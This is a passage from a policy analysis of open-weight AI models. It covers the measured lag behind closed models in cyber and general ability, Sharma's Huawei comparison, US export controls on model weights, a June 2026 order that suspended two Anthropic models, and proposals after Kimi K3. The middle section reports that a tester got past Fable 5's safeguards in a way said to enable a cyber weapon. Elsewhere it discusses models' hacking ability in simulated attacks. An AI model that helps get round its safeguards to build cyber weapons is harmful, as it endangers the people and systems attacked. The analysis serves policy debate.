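| July | Long simulated cyber attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| May | General ability | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The estimates differ largely because they measure different abilities. Open-weight models have caught up faster in general work than in hacking, and faster in short hacking tasks than in long attacks that require planning. AISI considers its longer estimate of the gap weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test models on. The estimates also cover different models, so the cyber figures for July and October don't show that the gap has widened. AISI earlier measured a gap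 of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six months on public ones. Developers may be training their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Measuring the lag only on public benchmarks could then make the runway look shorter than it is.

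Timing accounts for some of the rest. By Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, rather than 93, because the lag grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That would give a government more time to prepare if it had access to unreleased models, but not if it learned of them at launch.

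All these figures describe the past, but a policymaker wants to know when open-weight models will match today's best closed ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. GLM-5.2 took four months to match a model released before those two, and its successors could take more or less time to match the two themselves.

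Even so, the estimated lags look short compared with how long government studies take. The 2023 executive order allowed 270 days, or about nine months, for the NTIA report, which is longer than every lag in the table and almost three times Raschka's figure. An agency that began a similar study when a dangerous capability appeared in a closed model would probably finish too late. Testing is much faster. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on K3 a week after Moonshot announced it. Monitoring can therefore fit within the lag if officials set thresholds for action beforehand.

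### Sharma's comparison with Huawei

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University and a co-author of the articles on AI openness discussed earlier, accepts that misuse is a real risk. But in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, published in Lawfare, Sharma (2026) argues that the contest over which countries' models everyone else will build on is more important. She draws a comparison with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment.

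Huawei expanded with the help of Chinese state credit, which let poorer countries buy networks they could not otherwise afford. American officials feared that Beijing would spy through the equipment or shut it down in a war. Sharma points out that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of state espionage through a Huawei backdoor, and she argues that China's power comes from the dependence itself. Such dependence can be expensive to end. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, but approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

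Her other example is Ethiopia, which in 2006 accepted $1.5 billion in credit from ZTE, Huawei's state-controlled rival, to build a national network. The deal came without demands to liberalise the economy, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded the contracts without competition and lost bargaining power. It regained some only by splitting a later contract between ZTE and Huawei.

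Sharma thinks the comparison would fail if dependence were only a matter of weights, because a downloaded weight file can't be switched off from abroad. A country can copy it, run it on its own computers and keep it forever. She also notes that several flagship models in Southeast Asia deliberately combine American and Chinese bases.

She finds the dependence in what users need besides the weights. Running a large model takes computing power, and Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to bring customers to its cloud service. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. DeepSeek designed a data format for the next generation of Chinese processors, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its spring 2026 model running on the day of release. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, which may produce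 engineers who know its systems best. Above all, a country that has today's weights still needs the next release, which only the developer can supply.

She wants the United States to make a better offer of open models worth adopting, along with affordable computing power and finance, on terms that a sovereign state could defend at home. She opposes a general ban on Chinese models. Within the United States, she would accept inspections that treat open and closed models alike, and limits on what the government buys.

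### Objections to the comparison and the remedy

The comparison is weakest on the difficulty of switching. Replacing a network means sending engineers to thousands of sites, but Sharma herself says that moving a Chinese model onto American chips takes days, and she describes the present dependence as shallow. She worries that it will deepen as countries accumulate fine-tuned models, software and trained staff. That could happen, but a ministry has to repeat much of its fine-tuning for each new Qwen model anyway, as Llama's users did, and could switch to an American model then.

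A country depends on a supplier's next release only if it also has few other suppliers. Ethiopia improved its position by finding a second supplier, and countries that adopt open weights can already choose from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon. Raschka puts the best Chinese and American open-weight models about three months apart. If Beijing stopped all releases, a country that switched to the best American model would fall back about three months in general ability and keep every Chinese model it had downloaded. This loss is modest compared with being unable to repair a telephone network, though it would grow if American companies stopped publishing weights.

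The role of subsidy is also less clear than in the Huawei case. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for K3 and $15 per million output tokens, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) observes that Moonshot did not price the model as a discount substitute. K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Other Chinese models remain very cheap. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus. Someone who downloads K3 pays Moonshot nothing for the weights, but needs a lot of hardware to run 2.8 trillion parameters. This favours Sharma's view that whoever supplies the computing power has more leverage than whoever supplies the weights.

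However, that supplier is often American. Sharma notes that African projects for national AI rely heavily on US clouds, and that Malaysia, under American pressure, withdrew an announcement about running DeepSeek on Huawei chips within a day of making it. Her evidence of Chinese ambition is good, but these cases suggest that the popularity of China's models has so far given it little control over the rest of the system.

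The remedy also has problems. Sharma concedes that almost nobody in the United States is making the offer she wants, except perhaps Nvidia, whose deals create dependence on its chips. Meta and Amazon have released large open-weight models since she wrote, which increases the supply of models but doesn't provide finance or computing power. American models would give countries more choice, but those countries would still depend on an American company for the next release, and Meta's break with Llama in April showed how suddenly a developer can change course.

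The most serious objection to Sharma's remedy comes from Uren's side of the argument. An American open-weight model good enough to win customers from Moonshot would have to be close to the best closed models, so a programme that produced such models would shorten the time before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Sharma ranks dependence above misuse but never compares the size of the two harms. Dependence builds up over years, and governments can still reduce it by supporting other suppliers, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Her remedy would be easier to accept if it also required testing before release, which her proposal for equal inspections could allow.

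## Export controls and other limits on releasing weights

Testing before release can show that a model is dangerous, but officials also need legal power to act on the results. The United States has long relied on export controls for technology with military uses. Under these controls, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad, depending on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use.

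If a company in California shares controlled technology with a foreign employee, the regulations treat this as an export to the employee's home country, even if the technology never leaves the United States. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published in Lawfare, explains that BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

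Published technology is generally exempt from export controls. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is not controlled once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a guide from a US national laboratory, says that posting it on a public website is enough. Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains that, for the same reason, most open-source software needs no export licence.

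The exemption leaves out some encryption software and some computer files for making gun parts, so BIS could try to exclude model weights too. Some open-weight licences also may not meet the condition about dissemination. The licences for Llama 3.2 and Kimi K3, for example, put extra terms on large companies, which a strict reader might call restrictions.

### The ENFORCE Act and the Diffusion Rule

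In May 2024 Michael McCaul and members of both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act, which McCaul later defended by pointing to ChatBIT. It would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to license exports of AI systems that threaten national security and to restrict Americans' work on them with foreigners. A House committee approved the bill, but Congress never passed it.

Supporters of open models feared that such a power would end open release. Licensing requires checking who will receive an item, but a public download has no fixed list of recipients. Just Security argued that export controls on open models would force developers to verify their customers, "destroying the core of open access", while doing little about misuse inside the United States. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also wondered how the government could restrict the movement of code, especially open-source code.

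The fear was reasonable, since requiring a licence for open weights would in practice ban their publication. But the bill would only have created the power to require one, and the Biden administration might not have used that power on open weights. When BIS issued controls on weights under existing law eight months later, it excluded open models.

Those controls were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced on 13 January 2025. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also created 4E091, the first export category for model weights. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the category covered closed models that took at least 10²⁶ computational operations to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 400 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about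 42 trillion tokens.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* noted that sending such weights to most countries would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception if they stored the weights securely and kept them out of arms-embargoed countries. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also extended the controls to closed weights that foreign companies produced with advanced chips based on US technology, including fine-tuned versions.

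None of these controls applied to open-weight models, however large. The rule's security guidelines for overseas data centres required dedicated storage devices for controlled weights and limits on how fast data could leave them, but they explicitly allowed intentional publication. BIS could therefore stop a developer from sending its weights to a company in a less trusted country, but not from publishing them for everyone.

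The rule had some justification for controlling only closed weights. It protected them against theft and private transfer, and NTIA had found six months earlier that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. But the rule relied on developers to keep their most dangerous models closed.

BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, which is the same logic as NTIA's marginal risk test. A strong open release, even a Chinese one, could therefore have removed the controls on many American models. K3 beat all the other models Moonshot tested except Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so if the rule had been in force when K3 came out, only those two of the tested models would clearly have remained controlled.

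The rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that the head of BIS had told officials not to enforce it. Rozenshtein dates the rescission to President Trump's return to office, which is too early. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and the law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it.

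BIS formally removed 4E091, the only export category specific to model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Closed weights can still need a licence for certain recipients or uses, and BIS can still send their developer a letter saying that a licence is required.

### The June 2026 order

BIS had already used its powers against closed models that summer. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its foreign employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

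David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak a tester had found was narrow and revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

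Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal basis, depending on what it was meant to control. Weights are the clearest case because they are themselves technology. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and almost none of its customers. Some of the model's answers might also count as controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to build software for cyber attacks.

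A ban on all foreign use is harder to justify. BIS had long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server does not receive an export if they cannot download it, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export control law to remote access. Rozenshtein thought that without such a law, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

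The order therefore had a weaker legal basis than a control on the weights would have had, but it was much easier to enforce because every request went through computers that Anthropic could switch off. If the company had published Fable's weights a week earlier, everyone else's copies would have kept working even if it deleted its own. The exemption for published technology would probably also have covered those copies.

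The Commerce Department lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July. Cody (2026) concluded in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be true, but the government may also have lifted the order because it got the safeguards it wanted.

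In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Lawfare, 2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign customers learned from the order not to depend on American AI. The day after the shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a deliberate response. Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight, so the order could have affected only the timing and the advertising.

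They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, to about 61% of usage among its top models. The order can't explain much of that growth, which began in late 2024, because it was issued less than three weeks before their article appeared. But the order did give foreign companies a good reason to prefer a model they can run themselves.

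### Where export controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". This fits the regulations well. BIS can act while an American developer still holds the weights, and it can restrict the chips that developers everywhere need for their next models. It has much less power over weights that a Chinese company trains and stores in China, particularly now that it has withdrawn the Diffusion Rule's provisions on foreign-made weights.

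The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, lists the main chokepoints as chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and knowledge of how to build models. BIS has concentrated on computing power. Since 2009 it had treated renting out computing power as outside its regulations, so a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could rent them in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that removed 4E091, narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under arms embargoes.

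The threshold is 12 million units on BIS's scale of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their maximum speed, those chips would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit is low enough to obstruct training a frontier model on rented American chips, but it will not stop anyone from fine-tuning an existing model, which takes far less computing.

These controls also work slowly. They affect models that Chinese companies have yet to train, and those companies can turn to Chinese chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the chip controls a failure because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed while the controls were in force. But the gap might have narrowed faster without them. Just Security argued more moderately in August 2026 that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI when developers around the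 world share and adapt open weights.

### Proposals after Kimi K3

K3 led to calls for measures aimed more directly at Chinese open-weight models. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), a Lawfare article from November, examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it uses. A US ban could forbid Americans to publish, host or use certain weights. Officials could enforce a ban on publishing and hosting fairly easily, because both are public acts. Use is harder to detect, since a company can run a downloaded model on its own machines without an internet connection. The ban also would not bind other countries, such as Singapore, whose national model builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

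Narrower measures differ in whom they bind and what they could prevent:

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it could stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Moonshot to the Entity List | Exporters of US goods, software and technology | Some supplies for Moonshot's future models | Lost US sales and more reason for China to replace US suppliers |
| Liability for US hosts | Model-sharing sites and cloud companies | Easy access to dangerous models | Loss of lawful models that researchers and defenders use |
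| A ban on government purchases | Federal agencies and possibly their contractors | Government dependence on Chinese models | Less choice and possibly higher prices |
| Testing before release | US developers, and foreign ones that cooperate | Release of a dangerous model, if the law lets officials block it | Delay and expense, especially for small developers |
| Chinese limits on release | Developers in China | Future Chinese open-weight models | Foreign users lose access to new versions |

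Adding Moonshot to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to export to, would do little about K3. The list restricts only what Americans send to a company, so they could still download Moonshot's weights. Chinese companies already need a licence for advanced chips, and the November rule covers much of the computing they might rent. Listing Moonshot would mainly cut it off from other American products.

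One possible reason for listing Moonshot is the charge that it distilled American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. The accusation came five months before K3, and evidence that a company collected answers does not show how much its later models gained from them. Fable 5 is unlikely to have been K3's main source, since it was offline for nearly three of the five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Even if the charge is correct, a control on exporting weights would not have prevented the distillation, which needs only a model's answers. Closed developers could do more to prevent it by checking who their customers are.

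Making American hosts liable would affect access more directly. Hugging Face and the large cloud companies would probably remove models that could expose them to lawsuits, and casual users might not look for them elsewhere. Determined attackers could still get the files through BitTorrent or a foreign site. Hosts would also struggle to check every altered copy and might remove harmless ones to be safe. This could leave defenders without models such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate a break-in to its own systems.

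A ban on government purchases is easier to enforce because agencies control their own contracts. It would address the dependence that worries Sharma, but not misuse by private users. Agencies would also lose less under a ban now that Meta and Amazon have released large open-weight models, although any that need the strongest such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, would have to do without it.

Beijing could do more than Washington to limit Chinese releases. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, every public AI service in China must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before deployment, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. They take this as evidence that review before release is compatible with a fast-moving industry. The Chinese system is a limited precedent, because it includes controls on political content and models that passed it have still shown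 strong hacking skills. But Beijing could extend this process to cover publishing weights.

Testing before release has the strongest case because it is the only one of these measures that directly checks whether a model is dangerous. It can apply equally to American developers and, as MacCarthy argues, to open and closed models. It can sometimes cover foreign models too. The British and American institutes tested K3 before Moonshot released the weights. If K3 had failed, though, the institutes could only have warned defenders and asked Moonshot to wait.

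The Trump administration has not adopted equal testing. Its voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models. In August 2026, Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the White House wants to encourage American open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had said the administration was very interested in building American open models. The review's framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what the review covers as still unclear.

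This approach could help American developers, but it gives the government less warning about models it cannot recall. Shortly before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stricter system in which the government could block a frontier model if outside testers found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the standards and procedure for any such power. That would be particularly important for open weights, because developers cannot reverse a release and so need to know the rules beforehand.

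The First Amendment may limit any system that requires a licence to publish weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.
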